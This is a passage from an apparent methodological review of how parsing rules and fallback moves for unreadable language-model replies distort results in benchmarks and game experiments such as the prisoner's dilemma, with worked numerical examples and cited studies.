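Small models give unparseable replies more often in several of these studies. In Zhang and Martinez (2025), *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained network for others to run) judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. The models ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for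 52,500 judgments in all. The main prompt asked for a final line stating the verdict.

Overall, 5.8 per cent of the judgments contained no verdict that the program could read. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, failed 23 per cent of the time, which implies a combined failure rate of about 3 per cent for the other six, including the newer Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma 3 1B's output averaged 131 characters, against at least 738 for every other model, so the token limit probably didn't cause its failures. The model seems to have stopped without writing the verdict in the requested form.

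Zhang and Martinez's second prompt differed from the first only in also asking for a difficulty rating from 1 to 5, but it made many more of Gemma 3 1B's judgments unreadable. They dropped an answer from a model's results if fewer than three of its ten judgments were readable. With the second prompt, they dropped 119 of the 250 answers from Gemma 3 1B's results. In most other combinations of model, prompt and question set they dropped few or none, and never more than 13.

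These failures were also clustered on particular answers. An answer is lost only if there are at least eight failures out of ten. If failures had been scattered at random, only about 36 per cent of the answers would have had that many, even if all the model's failures had occurred under the second prompt. The actual share was 48 per cent. In a game experiment that replaces failures with a fixed action, this clustering would make the model's choices look consistent.

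Model size is not a reliable guide, however. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 open-weight models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters on 15 standard benchmarks. They told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" and the answer, then used a search pattern to extract what followed those words. A reply without them scored as wrong, which is in effect a fixed fallback. To find out how many answers were correct, the researchers had another language model grade the full replies. Its grades matched those of human annotators in 97.5 per cent of 3,212 checks.

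The next table gives the accuracy that some of the models lost through parsing failures alone, in percentage points.

| Model | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Open-ended mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 2.6 | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3 3B | 8.5 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.1 | 0.1 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
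| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

On questions about a passage, larger Llama models lost steadily less accuracy to unreadable replies. In mathematics, the largest Llama model had by far the greatest loss, at 29 points, and more than 60 per cent of its replies were unreadable. Since unreadable replies were scored as wrong, this implies that a little under half of them contained the right answer. The Qwen and Gemma models lost almost nothing on passage questions at any size, so a small model from one family can follow a format better than a much larger one from another.

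Choosing a letter resembles choosing between "cooperate" and "defect", so the multiple-choice column is relevant to games. Its small losses include only replies in which the parser found nothing after "Final answer:" or did not find those words at all. Qwen-3 32B lost half a point this way and another 23.3 points because the extracted text did not exactly match the correct letter. A game program would have the same trouble if it extracted "Cooperate, since B did" and the permitted action was just "Cooperate". Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues count the two losses separately, but a game experiment that reports a fallback rate should include both.

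The rates in these studies will also go out of date. None of the studies tested the most capable commercial models of late 2026, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025. Newer models may well follow formats better, but the refusals came from models that could write one word and did not, so better formatting alone would not remove them.

### Language, prompt and sampling

Many game experiments compare the same model across languages or framings, so differences in failure rates within one model affect their results more than differences between models. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) measured such differences directly in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They gave 15 open-weight models clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese and asked whether each note contained an error. The reply had to be exactly four lines: evidence, analysis, a confidence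 score, and "Error: Yes" or "Error: No". Replies failed because they added text, left out the last field or otherwise broke the format.

The researchers ran each model on four sets of notes, with two prompts and two decoding methods, for a total of 240 runs. One prompt was neutral, and the other told the model to prefer "no error" when in doubt. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities. In 231 runs, no more than 5 per cent of the replies failed to parse, and the table lists the other nine runs.

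| Model | Language of the notes | Prompt | Decoding | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical 8B | Chinese | Neutral | Greedy | 24.5% |
| UltraMedical 70B | Japanese | Cautious | Sampling | 22.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | Japanese | Neutral | Sampling | 14.9% |
| UltraMedical 8B | Chinese | Neutral | Sampling | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chinese | Cautious | Sampling | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chinese | Neutral | Sampling | 9.0% |
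| UltraMedical 8B | Japanese | Neutral | Sampling | 8.8% |
| UltraMedical 70B | Japanese | Cautious | Greedy | 7.5% |
| UltraMedical 8B | English | Neutral | Sampling | 7.4% |

Only three models appear, and eight of the nine runs used Chinese or Japanese notes. The instructions in those runs were in the language of the notes, but the field names stayed in English so that one parser could handle all three languages. Mixing languages may have caused some of the failures, for instance if a model translated "Error". Two of the three models are versions of Llama 3 with further training on medical text. The failure rate of the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B never exceeded 5 per cent, which suggests that specialist training can make a model worse at following formats.

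Sampling sometimes produced fewer parsing failures than greedy decoding and sometimes more. It cut UltraMedical 8B's failures on Chinese notes from 24.5 to 9.5 per cent, but with the cautious prompt it raised UltraMedical 70B's failures on Japanese notes from 7.5 to 22.0 per cent. A pilot in one language, or with one setting, would have missed most of this variation.

With the neutral prompt and greedy decoding, UltraMedical 8B failed on 24.5 per cent of the Chinese notes and at most 5 per cent of either English set. In a game with a "defect" fallback, those failure rates would make a model that cooperates 80 per cent of the time in both languages look 16 to 20 percentage points less cooperative in Chinese than in English. A researcher might then attribute the gap to culture.

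### When failures make little difference

Two of the studies checked whether parsing failures affected their results, and both found small effects. Zhang and Beheshti gave models matched pairs of notes, one with an error and one without, and their main measure was the share of pairs in which a model judged both notes correctly. They normally skipped a pair if either reply was unreadable. When they instead replaced unreadable replies with random verdicts, no model's average changed by more than 0.4 percentage points, and the same 13 of the 15 models stayed below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

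This is good evidence that the failures did not produce the study's main finding. It is weaker evidence about any single run, because each average covers 16 runs, most of which had few failures. UltraMedical 8B's average moved by 0.3 points, but if the whole change came from the run with 24.5 per cent failures, that run's result moved by about 5 points. The random verdicts were also right as often as the model's readable ones, so the check assumes rather than tests that unreadable replies resemble readable ones.

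Zhang and Martinez used a harsher test. They calculated each model's total error rate with every unreadable verdict counted as an acceptance of the answer, then with every one counted as a rejection, and then with all of them dropped. The rate never changed by more than 0.061 for any model, and for five of the seven it changed by less than 0.02.

The choice of measure explains much of this stability. The total error rate is the share of wrong answers that a model accepts plus the share of correct answers that it rejects. Counting unreadable verdicts as acceptances raises the first share and lowers the second, so the two changes largely cancel if unreadable verdicts are about equally common for correct and wrong answers. The acceptance rate is a single share, so nothing offsets the change. For Gemma 3 1B, with 23 per cent of verdicts unreadable, it would differ by 23 percentage points between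 the two substitutions. A cooperation rate is also a single share, so the figure of 0.061 does not show how far a fallback could move it, even in a one-shot game.

Both checks also depend on the questions being separate, so that an unreadable verdict on one clinical note doesn't change the next note. In a repeated game, however, a substituted move affects the rounds that follow.

In repeated games, failures can also depend more on earlier play, because the history in the prompt changes with the players' moves and can grow each round. If models are as reluctant to act after a betrayal as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 were to judge a refusal to help, their failures will cluster in the rounds just after a defection. A "defect" fallback would then record those failures as retaliation in the same rounds where the experimenter wants to know whether the model retaliates or forgives.

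## Strict and lenient parsers compared

In one recent experiment, a parser that accepted only pure JSON removed a model from the results. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) put language models into groups of four and gave each group a shared store for notes, without telling the models that anyone else used it. Two of the four each held half of a calculation, so neither could finish without reading what the other had saved. The models were not playing for payoffs, but the program had to turn each reply into a permitted operation, as a game program does. The four operations were listing the notes, reading one, writing one and submitting an answer.

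One researcher built the original program, and a second rebuilt it from a written protocol, at first with new wording for the prompts and tasks. The second researcher's first parser required the whole reply to be a single JSON value. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote prose before its JSON, so the parser rejected 309 of its replies. The program retried a failed request once and removed the model from its group after a second failure. The researchers excluded any group in which the removed model held half of the shared calculation, and they lost all 50 groups in the cell this way.

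None of the 309 replies had hit the token limit. The original program's parser, which keeps everything from the first opening bracket to the last closing one, would have accepted 308 of them. These 308 are missed extractions, meaning that each reply contains a choice but the parser in use returns nothing.

Only this re-reading isolates the parser's effect. When the second researcher switched to the bracket rule, no Haiku group was lost and the model coordinated in all 50, but the prompts and tasks had changed at the same time. The original program also sent its requests directly to Anthropic, while the second researcher used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The route can affect the replies. In a later test with GPT-5.4 mini, 50 requests sent directly to OpenAI produced no replies containing several JSON objects, but the same 50 sent through OpenRouter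 produced seven in one run and eight in another. Even the re-reading can't show what the Haiku groups would have done if the program had carried out those 308 operations.

The researchers excluded the failed groups, so the cell is empty and nobody will mistake it for a finding. An early version of the original program instead used a fixed fallback, recording an unparseable reply as an empty submission. A model had read another's note in only 2 of the 50 excluded groups, so that fallback would probably have made Haiku seem to hardly ever coordinate.

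Claude Sonnet 5 also put prose before its JSON, but this caused failures only among the two instances in each group that had self-contained sums instead of half of the shared calculation. The strict parser ended the runs of 96 of the 100 instances with self-contained sums and none of the 100 with half of the shared calculation. The same model's failure rate under the same parser can therefore vary widely between tasks.

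The bracket rule also led to the loss of a cell. In the same series of runs, GPT-5.4 gave 235 replies with two or more JSON objects, and as many as 16 in one reply. The rule rejects such replies, so the researchers excluded 49 of the 50 groups. Some replies repeated an operation, some listed several in sequence, and at least one included an invented response from the store. A parser that kept the first object would have accepted these replies but carried out only the first operation. In a repeated game, keeping the first object would work for a model that writes out its moves for several rounds ahead, but would misread one that made a choice, reconsidered and wrote a different one.

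### The same text under several rules

In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) parsed stored replies again under different rules. They studied tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to run a function. They gave each of five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder 100 programming problems and a tool for testing code. The server's parser recognized a call only inside a particular pair of tags, and it detected no calls from any of the five models.

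The next table shows how many of each model's first 100 replies contained a call under each of four rules. The first rule copies the server's parser, which looks for one pair of tags, and the second looks for a different pair. The third accepts JSON without tags, and the fourth looks for text shaped like a call that names the testing tool and includes Python code.

| Model size (parameters) | Either tag rule | JSON without tags | Call to the testing tool |
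|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 billion | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 billion | 0 | 22 | 21 |
| 14 billion | 0 | 42 | 36 |
| 32 billion | 0 | 100 | 80 |

A researcher with only the server's count would conclude that no model in this family uses the tool. Under the looser rules, measured use rises steeply with model size. But those rules give counts for the largest model that differ by 20 replies in 100, so dropping the tag requirement doesn't settle how often it made a call. The last rule may also have missed some calls, because Wang and Sang kept only the first 4,000 characters of each reply, and 18 of the largest model's replies reached that limit.

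Wang and Sang found no reply in their archive that the server's parser had wrongly rejected under its own rules. The models had written their calls in a form it did not accept. For the same reason, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.00 on a set of simple tasks in a public benchmark of tool calls. Wang and Sang re-read 100 of its replies with a program that looked for JSON calls but did not repair faulty JSON or use the answer key. The program recovered 97 calls, and the benchmark's checker marked 92 of them correct.

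A parser made for this model family did no better when installed alone. It recovered none of 200 calls because it looked for tags that the model wrote only when the prompt template showed them. With the matching template, it recovered 196. Whether a parser is lenient enough therefore depends on the prompt used with it.

Wang and Sang also changed only the parser during a training run in which a model learned from the results of its own tool calls. The number of calls carried out rose from 10 to 16,844, but the resulting model solved 427 of 542 test problems, compared with 430 for the model trained with the mismatched parser, a difference well within chance. A parser can therefore greatly change the record of a model's actions with little effect on its test score. In game experiments, changing that record can change the result itself, because a cooperation rate is a count of recorded actions.

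*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) made a similar comparison with a parser that works in several steps. Three copies of a model answered a multiple-choice question, discussed it for three rounds and answered again. The paper classifies each debate by whether the majority was right at the start and at the end, calling a change from right to wrong a collapse and a change from wrong to right a correction. The parser looks first for "Final Answer" and a letter, then for looser phrases, then for an option letter standing alone. If these fail, it takes the last valid letter in the reply.

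They removed the parser's last step and reran it on 1,620 stored debates. The stricter parser could label both majorities in 957, and 55 of those moved to a different class. A debate can change class even when both majorities can still be labeled, because each majority comes from three votes. If the parser finds no letter in one reply, the other two votes decide, and if they differ, the program picks the alphabetically first letter. Even with the original parser, this tie rule decided 321 of 3,240 majorities.

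The label changed in only 55 of 957 debates, or about 6 per cent, but 25 of those changes involved the label "collapse". Collapses made up just 3.7 per cent of the study's 6,925 debates, a rate that would give about 35 in 957. The 25 changes may partly cancel out, and without human labels nobody can tell which parser was right about them. The 957 debates are also not a fair sample, because most of those that lost their labels contained long replies from Qwen models.

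The study's comparison between models was less sensitive to how unread answers were counted. Li and colleagues found that models that readily change their answers in a short preliminary test also tend to have more debates that collapse, with a rank correlation of 0.860. When they counted unread answers in the newer test runs as changes of answer, the correlation fell only to 0.843.

### Pattern matching and model-based parsers

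An older paper, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), compared a search pattern with a parser that is itself a language model. It mainly tested whether requiring a format makes a model reason worse, but it also used both parsers to score answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The pattern matched the words "The final answer is" followed immediately by digits. The model-based parser was Claude 3 Haiku, instructed to extract the final answer.

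| Model | Correct by pattern | Correct by model-based parser | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8% | 69.3% | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 52.4% | 42.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7% | 75.5% | 31.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4% | 85.8% | 18.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9% | 55.7% | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5% | 86.0% | 3.5 |

The pattern changed the ranking as well as the scores. Llama 3 8B scored above GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash with the pattern, but 20 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14 below Gemini with the model-based parser. The pattern's scores depended heavily on how each model phrased its last sentence. A pattern this narrow would miss "The final answer is $460" because of the dollar sign. Even a strict rule can extract the wrong answer, since this one would read "The final answer is 1,200" as 1.

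These models are long out of date, and results with newer ones vary widely. Abrahamsson and colleagues had two rules for checking a submitted answer. One accepted any text containing exactly one whole number, and the other required the text to be that number and nothing else. Re-scoring the original program's results with the stricter rule changed none of the counts, probably because models seldom add prose when filling in an "answer" field. But in the benchmark study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, exact matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score on multiple-choice questions by 23 points, and the JSON-only parser wiped out Claude Haiku 4.5's whole cell. Researchers therefore need to test a parser on a model's replies, however new or strong the model is.

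### What leniency costs

A lenient parser misses fewer actions than a strict one, but it makes more false extractions, in which it returns an action that the reply doesn't choose. Strict formats make this error rare because they leave only one place for the action. A parser that searches prose can return an action that the model considered and rejected.

| Reply | Rule | Entry in the record | Choice in the reply |
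|---|---|---|---|
| "I will cooperate. B has given me no reason to defect." | Take the last action named | Defect | Cooperate |
| "I could defect and earn more, but I will cooperate." | Take the first action named | Defect | Cooperate |
| "The answer is C, as far as I can tell." (options A to J) | Take the last capital letter standing alone | I | C |
| "As this is round 3 of the auction, I bid 40." | Take the first number | 3 | 40 |
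| "Cooperation has served us both well so far." | Have a model infer the action | Cooperate | None |

A model-based parser should handle the first four replies, but the fifth poses a risk specific to this kind of parser. That reply leans towards cooperation without choosing it, and a parser told to name the action may name the likely one. The recorded action would then be the parser's guess at what the other model would have chosen. Something similar could happen with word problems if a reply stops before its last line and the parser completes the calculation.

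The next table uses 1,000 invented replies from a one-shot game. Human readers classify 600 as cooperation, 300 as defection and 100 as no choice. The strict parser misses a quarter of the choices of each kind but never records an action that the model didn't choose. The lenient parser misses very few choices but sometimes records an action that the model only discussed.

| Choice found by human readers | Replies | Strict parser: cooperate / defect / nothing | Lenient parser: cooperate / defect / nothing |
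|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 600 | 450 / 0 / 150 | 560 / 30 / 10 |
| Defect | 300 | 0 / 225 / 75 | 10 / 285 / 5 |
| None | 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 20 / 40 / 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 / 225 / 325 | 590 / 355 / 55 |

The strict parser misses 225 of the 900 choices (25 per cent), and the lenient parser misses 15 (1.7 per cent). Of the lenient parser's 945 extractions, 100 (10.6 per cent) are false. In 40 of these it reversed the choice, and in the other 60 it found an action in a reply that contained no choice.

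Which parser measures cooperation more accurately depends on how the experimenter treats unparseable replies. According to the human readers, the model cooperates in 66.7 per cent of its choices. If the experimenter excludes unparseable replies, the strict parser also gives 66.7 per cent, because it misses the same share of both actions, while the lenient parser gives 62.4. If the experimenter records them as "defect", the strict parser gives 45.0 per cent and the lenient one 59.0, compared with 60.0 for a perfect parser. A fixed fallback favours a lenient parser because missed extractions then distort the rate substantially. Under exclusion, missed extractions do no harm if they fall evenly on both actions, so false extractions are the larger problem.

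Missed extractions are also easier to notice than false ones. They show up in the fallback rate, which here is 32.5 per cent for the strict parser and 5.5 per cent for the lenient one. False extractions look like ordinary moves, so the fallback rates do not reveal that a tenth of the lenient parser's extractions were wrong. If only one condition's prompt asks for reasoning, that condition will probably produce more mentions of rejected actions and therefore more false extractions, which the fallback rate would not show.

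Many parsers try strict rules first and looser ones only if those fail. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, parsed arithmetic answers from 53 models this way. The prompt told each model to put its answer in a box with a typesetting command. People checked the parser on 500 replies.

| Where the parser found the answer | Share of replies | False extractions |
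|---|---|---|
| In the box | 68.4% | 0.3% |
| After a phrase such as "The answer is" | 22.3% | 1.8% |
| In a block of code | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| In the last lines of the reply | 4.2% | 8.7% |

The errors increase as the rules loosen, as expected, but the exact rates are uncertain. If the 500 replies were divided in these proportions, only about 21 reached the last step, and 8.7 per cent of 21 is about two replies. Srivastava and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 98.7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with rates of 72 to 94 per cent for the separate steps.

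Their parser has another weakness that a game program could easily copy. After extracting a candidate answer, it runs a check, which for sorting problems accepts only a correctly sorted list. If the final answer is wrong, the parser searches elsewhere in the reply and may find a correct list that the model later abandoned, which raises the score. A game parser can safely check whether an action is on the permitted list, but not whether it is the action the experimenter expects or whether it fits the model's stated reasons.

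Some multi-step parsers always return an answer, because their last step picks a permitted one at random. A typical parser looks for a set phrase such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, then for a looser phrase, then for the last option letter in the text, and picks at random only if all three searches fail. On a test with ten options, the random pick is right one time in ten. In a game with two actions, it works like the coin-toss fallback. If the lenient parser in the worked example ended this way, it would record cooperation in about 62 per cent of the 1,000 replies and report no failures. Researchers can count the random picks only if the program records which step supplied each action.

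### Checking a parser against human labels

Researchers can measure both kinds of error by having people read a sample of replies and record the choice in each, without seeing what the parser returned. The sample must include replies from which the parser extracted nothing, because all the missed extractions are among them. It must also be large enough to reveal rare errors. If people check 300 randomly chosen extractions and find no mistakes, the true rate of false extractions could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

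Human labels can be wrong too. Wang and Sang validated the rule behind the last column of their table on 98 replies, chosen to include plenty of clear calls, doubtful cases and replies without a call. The first reader disagreed with the rule on 13 of them. In most of these, the reader mistook a block of code for the answer and stopped before reaching the call that followed. In one, the text given to the reader had been cut off before the call.

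The reader re-examined the 13 replies on which they had disagreed with the rule and reversed 10 judgments, all in the rule's favour. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.71 to 0.94. Wang and Sang do not treat the increase as evidence of reliability, because re-examining only the disagreements with a rule can only increase agreement with it. They gave a second reader all the stored text of each reply, and a third reader settled the 15 replies on which the first two and the rule were not unanimous, going against the rule on 6. The final kappa was 0.87, and 36 of the 40 clear calls in the sample were real. If the same proportion holds for the largest model, about 72 of its 80 apparent calls were real.

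The human check should also cover the parser that produced the results. Tam and colleagues had people check 300 extractions by GPT-4 Turbo, which matched the human reading 97.7 per cent of the time, but they used Claude 3 Haiku for the parsing in their comparison. They chose Haiku because it agreed best with GPT-4 Turbo among the cheaper models they tried (kappa 0.86). That agreement is indirect evidence of Haiku's accuracy, and weaker than their description of the method as a "perfect text parser" suggests.

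Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) ran a much larger check in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*. They tested eight models as travel assistants in realistic conversations, so they couldn't ask for answers in a fixed format. Instead, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters extracted the prices, times and routes from the replies. People judged 5,760 of these extractions, 90 for each combination of task and model, and two people agreed closely on a subset they both judged (kappa 0.94).

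The parser was right in 95 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Its accuracy also varied by model, from 93.5 per cent on replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.6 per cent on those from Command A. This difference in error rates could account for several points of difference between two models' scores, and a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden the variation between models.

Kartáč and colleagues then corrected their results with prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method takes the parser's average over all replies and adds the average difference between the human and parser readings in a random sample. Suppose a parser reads 5,000 one-shot replies, each of which contains a choice, and records 62 per cent cooperation. In a random sample of 300, the parser finds 183 cooperative choices (61 per cent) and human readers find 198 (66 per cent). The correction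 adds 5 points, so the estimate becomes 67 per cent.

If the parser's labels differ from the readers' on 21 of the 300 replies, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.6 points. The human labels alone would give 66 per cent with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the parser's labels for the other replies add information even though they are biased. The method needs no assumption about why the parser makes mistakes, but the checked replies must be a random sample of the cell in question. Like any correction made after the experiment, it can't recover how a repeated game would have gone if every move had been read correctly.

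## What published game experiments do with unparseable replies

Published experiments record unparseable replies as different moves, even in the same game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) both record a defection when a model's replies in a prisoner's dilemma stay unparseable. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues record cooperation. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), in which models negotiate over regulations, records a failed reply as opposition.

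The table compares these four rules with the one in Abrahamsson and colleagues' rebuilt program. These examples are not a representative sample, so they don't show how common each rule is.

| Study | Game | What the parser reads | Attempts per decision | Entry after the last failure | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Ten-round prisoner's dilemma | Free text | 3 | Defect | None in 40,000 decisions by one model; a 2% limit per run for the rest |
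| Ye and colleagues | Ten-round prisoner's dilemma | A valid action | 2 | Defect | Not given with the rule |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma on a network | JSON, with repairs | Up to 10 | Cooperate | No parsing failures for the main model |
| Andric | Negotiation among five parties | One of five action words after "ACTION:" | 1 (no retry described) | Oppose | At most 5.3% of turns in the main cells with reasoning |
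| Abrahamsson and colleagues | Coordination through shared notes | A single JSON value | 2 | No entry; the model leaves the group | All 50 groups lost in one cell |

The table omits some rules. Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek program chose a random move, and Pires and colleagues left invalid opinions out of their averages. Andric's program has a second fallback for a condition in which each agent keeps private notes in five fields. If a reply omits a field, the program keeps the agent's text from the previous turn, and the agent then reads that text as if it were current.

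Sometimes a reader would have to find the rule in the code. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which agents can repost or reply to one another, and the study's main outcomes are measures of the links these actions create. If an agent names an invalid target, the program converts the choice "according to the simulation's parsing rules", but the description of the set-up doesn't include what the choice becomes. Converting it to "do nothing" would remove a link, while redirecting it to another post would add a link that the agent did not choose.

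Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues call their "cooperate" fallback a "safe default" because it keeps the simulation running. It is probably harmless in their main results, since they saw no parsing failures from the model they used there. But that doesn't rule out lost server connections, which trigger the same fallback, or failures in the other eight models. The researchers chose their main model by comparing all nine with human players, and the fallback would have made any model that kept failing look more cooperative in that comparison. They also noticed that formatting errors were most common in the first round, when a substituted move can affect the most later rounds.

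### When a failure counts as a result

Some researchers count a failed reply as a result because a model that returns no usable answer has failed at its task. The benchmark parser that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined, for example, scores a reply with no readable answer as wrong. Others object that a default action doesn't show what the model would have chosen. Andric takes this view of cells with many failures and reports them "operationally, not behaviorally".

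Whether to count failures as zero or leave them out depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose model A earns an average of 60 points in negotiations with readable replies, but a quarter of its negotiations end with an unreadable reply and earn nothing. Model B earns 50 points on average and never fails. A scores 45 if failures count as zero and 60 if they are left out, while B scores 50 either way. A company that wants a negotiator for its present software should choose B. A researcher who wants to know which model bargains better has some reason to favour A, as long as A's failures were not concentrated in the hardest negotiations.

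Zero is a sensible score in that example because a collapsed negotiation earns nothing. A prisoner's dilemma has no natural score for an unreadable reply. Recording "defect" describes a deployed system correctly only if that system would also defect when it could not read the model's reply. Even then, the result describes the whole system, including the parser and the fallback.

The same distinction applies to comparisons between conditions. In Zhang and Beheshti's study, for example, one model had a higher failure rate on Chinese notes than on English ones. A company that serves both markets needs to know about that gap, but a researcher studying the model's choices needs the rate among readable replies and its worst-case bounds.

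When a model simulates human players, a move substituted for an unreadable reply could represent a participant's missed deadline if the human experiment used the same rule and people missed deadlines about as often as the model gave unreadable replies. Otherwise, the substitution adds a kind of behaviour that the human data do not contain. In Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' study, simulated players varied less from one another than the human volunteers did. Frequent use of a fixed fallback would distort this kind of comparison.

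### Can a "defect" fallback create an effect?

Han and colleagues tested whether the size of the payoffs changes how often models cooperate. They multiplied all the payoffs by one of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so a player who cares only about payoffs should behave the same way at every scale. Five models each played against copies of themselves in five languages, making 200,000 decisions in total. The difference in cooperation rate between a model's most and least cooperative scales ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64 for Grok 4.20.

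The researchers defend their fallback by arguing that recording failures as defection can only lower measured cooperation, so it cannot have produced the cooperation they report. They also argue that if failures became more common at larger payoffs, the fallback would shrink the differences between payoff scales rather than create them.

The argument about the level of cooperation holds for the substituted move itself, which is never recorded as cooperation, but it is less certain for later moves. Qwen3 235B was slightly more likely to cooperate after the other player defected than after it cooperated, so a substituted defection could make a Qwen opponent more cooperative. However, all the models had a stronger tendency to repeat their own last move, so a model with a substituted "defect" in its history will probably defect again. The fallback probably lowers measured cooperation overall,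 but this depends on how the models play.

The argument about differences between scales does not hold in general. The next table shows three cases in which the fallback rate is zero at the smallest payoffs and 10 per cent at the largest. The calculations assume that the unreadable replies would have been cooperative as often as the readable ones, and they ignore any effect on later rounds.

| True cooperation, smallest to largest payoffs | Recorded cooperation | Effect of the fallback |
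|---|---|---|
| 80% to 80% | 80% to 72% | Creates a gap of 8 points |
| 70% to 80% | 70% to 72% | Shrinks a gap of 10 points to 2 |
| 80% to 70% | 80% to 63% | Widens a gap of 10 points to 17 |

The defence applies only to the middle row, where parsing failures are most common at the payoff scale that produces the most cooperation. Han and colleagues found that their models often moved in opposite directions as payoffs grew. A fallback rate that rose with the payoffs would therefore hide part of the effect in some models and exaggerate it in others.

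### What a limit of 2 per cent allows

Han and colleagues also set a 2 per cent limit on the fallback rate. When a collection run finishes, their program flags the run if its rate is above that limit, but does not stop it. For five of the six models in the full data set, they describe this check as the only available bound. The strength of that bound depends on the size of a run, which their account of the check does not give.

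One model's full set of games contains 40,000 decisions. If that set counts as one run, the limit allows 800 substituted moves. A single cell (one model in one language at one payoff scale) also contains 800 decisions, so in that case every move in a cell could be a substitute without the run exceeding the limit.

The researchers' main comparison pools the five languages, which gives 4,000 decisions at each scale. If all 800 permitted substitutions fell at one scale, the fallback rate there would be 20 per cent, and recorded cooperation could be up to 20 points too low, not counting any effect on later moves. That is more than the gap between scales for Claude (8 points) or Qwen (10 points), though less than the gap for GPT-5.4 Nano (24 points) or Grok (64 points). If each run covered only one scale, the 2 per cent limit would keep the direct error at each scale to at most 2 points.

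The study also offers more convincing evidence than the direction of the bias or the limit. The researchers logged every decision by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and no reply in any of the 50 cells needed a retry, so the fallback did not contribute to that model's 19-point gap. They also report that one model's 40,000 decisions used about 80,000 output tokens, or about two each. Replies that short can hold little more than an option's name, without the hedging and long explanations that cause parsing to fail.

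The opening moves provide another check, because no earlier substitution can have affected them. Claude's first-round cooperation varied by 18 percentage points between scales. The fallback could explain this alone only if at least 72 of the 400 opening replies at one scale had each failed three times. The fallback probably had little effect on the study's main finding, because failures seem to have been rare. A "defect" fallback could still bias results if failures were more common.

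A low fallback rate could matter more for another of the study's results. Han and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with four simple strategies, including always cooperating and always defecting, and counted how many records matched a strategy exactly. If 2 per cent of moves were replaced at random, about 18 per cent of the ten-move records would contain at least one substitute. Because the substitute is defection, a player who meant to cooperate every time would then usually match none of the four strategies, while one who always defects would still match perfectly.

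### How a difference in failures could look like amplification

Ye and colleagues found a much larger difference between conditions, and it shows how hard it can be to rule out a fallback using only summary figures. They told models to play as a strategic competitor, describing the role in either ordinary prose or a bulleted list. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose version and 23.0 per cent with the list. Against four scripted opponents, the format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction between models can amplify the effect of a small change in wording.

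Because the fallback is "defect", the share of moves that are substitutes can't exceed the defection rate, which is 1.8 per cent with the prose version and 77 per cent with the list.

Such a gap in parsing failures could affect measured cooperation even if the model's strategy stayed the same. Suppose that GPT-5.2 plays tit-for-tat in both the prose and list versions, that all its replies to the prose version are readable, and that the fallback action replaces 30 per cent of its replies to the list version. The table gives its expected cooperation over ten rounds.

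| Opponent | No failures | 30% substituted | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat program | 100% | 39% | 61 |
| Random | 55% | 38.5% | 16.5 |
| Always defects | 10% | 7% | 3 |
| Average of the four scripted opponents | | | 28 |
| Another copy of the model | 100% | 23% | 77 |

The calculated falls of 28 and 77 points are very close to the measured changes of 27 and 75. Parsing failures could therefore produce both the apparent format effect and its apparent amplification, even if the model's strategy never changed.

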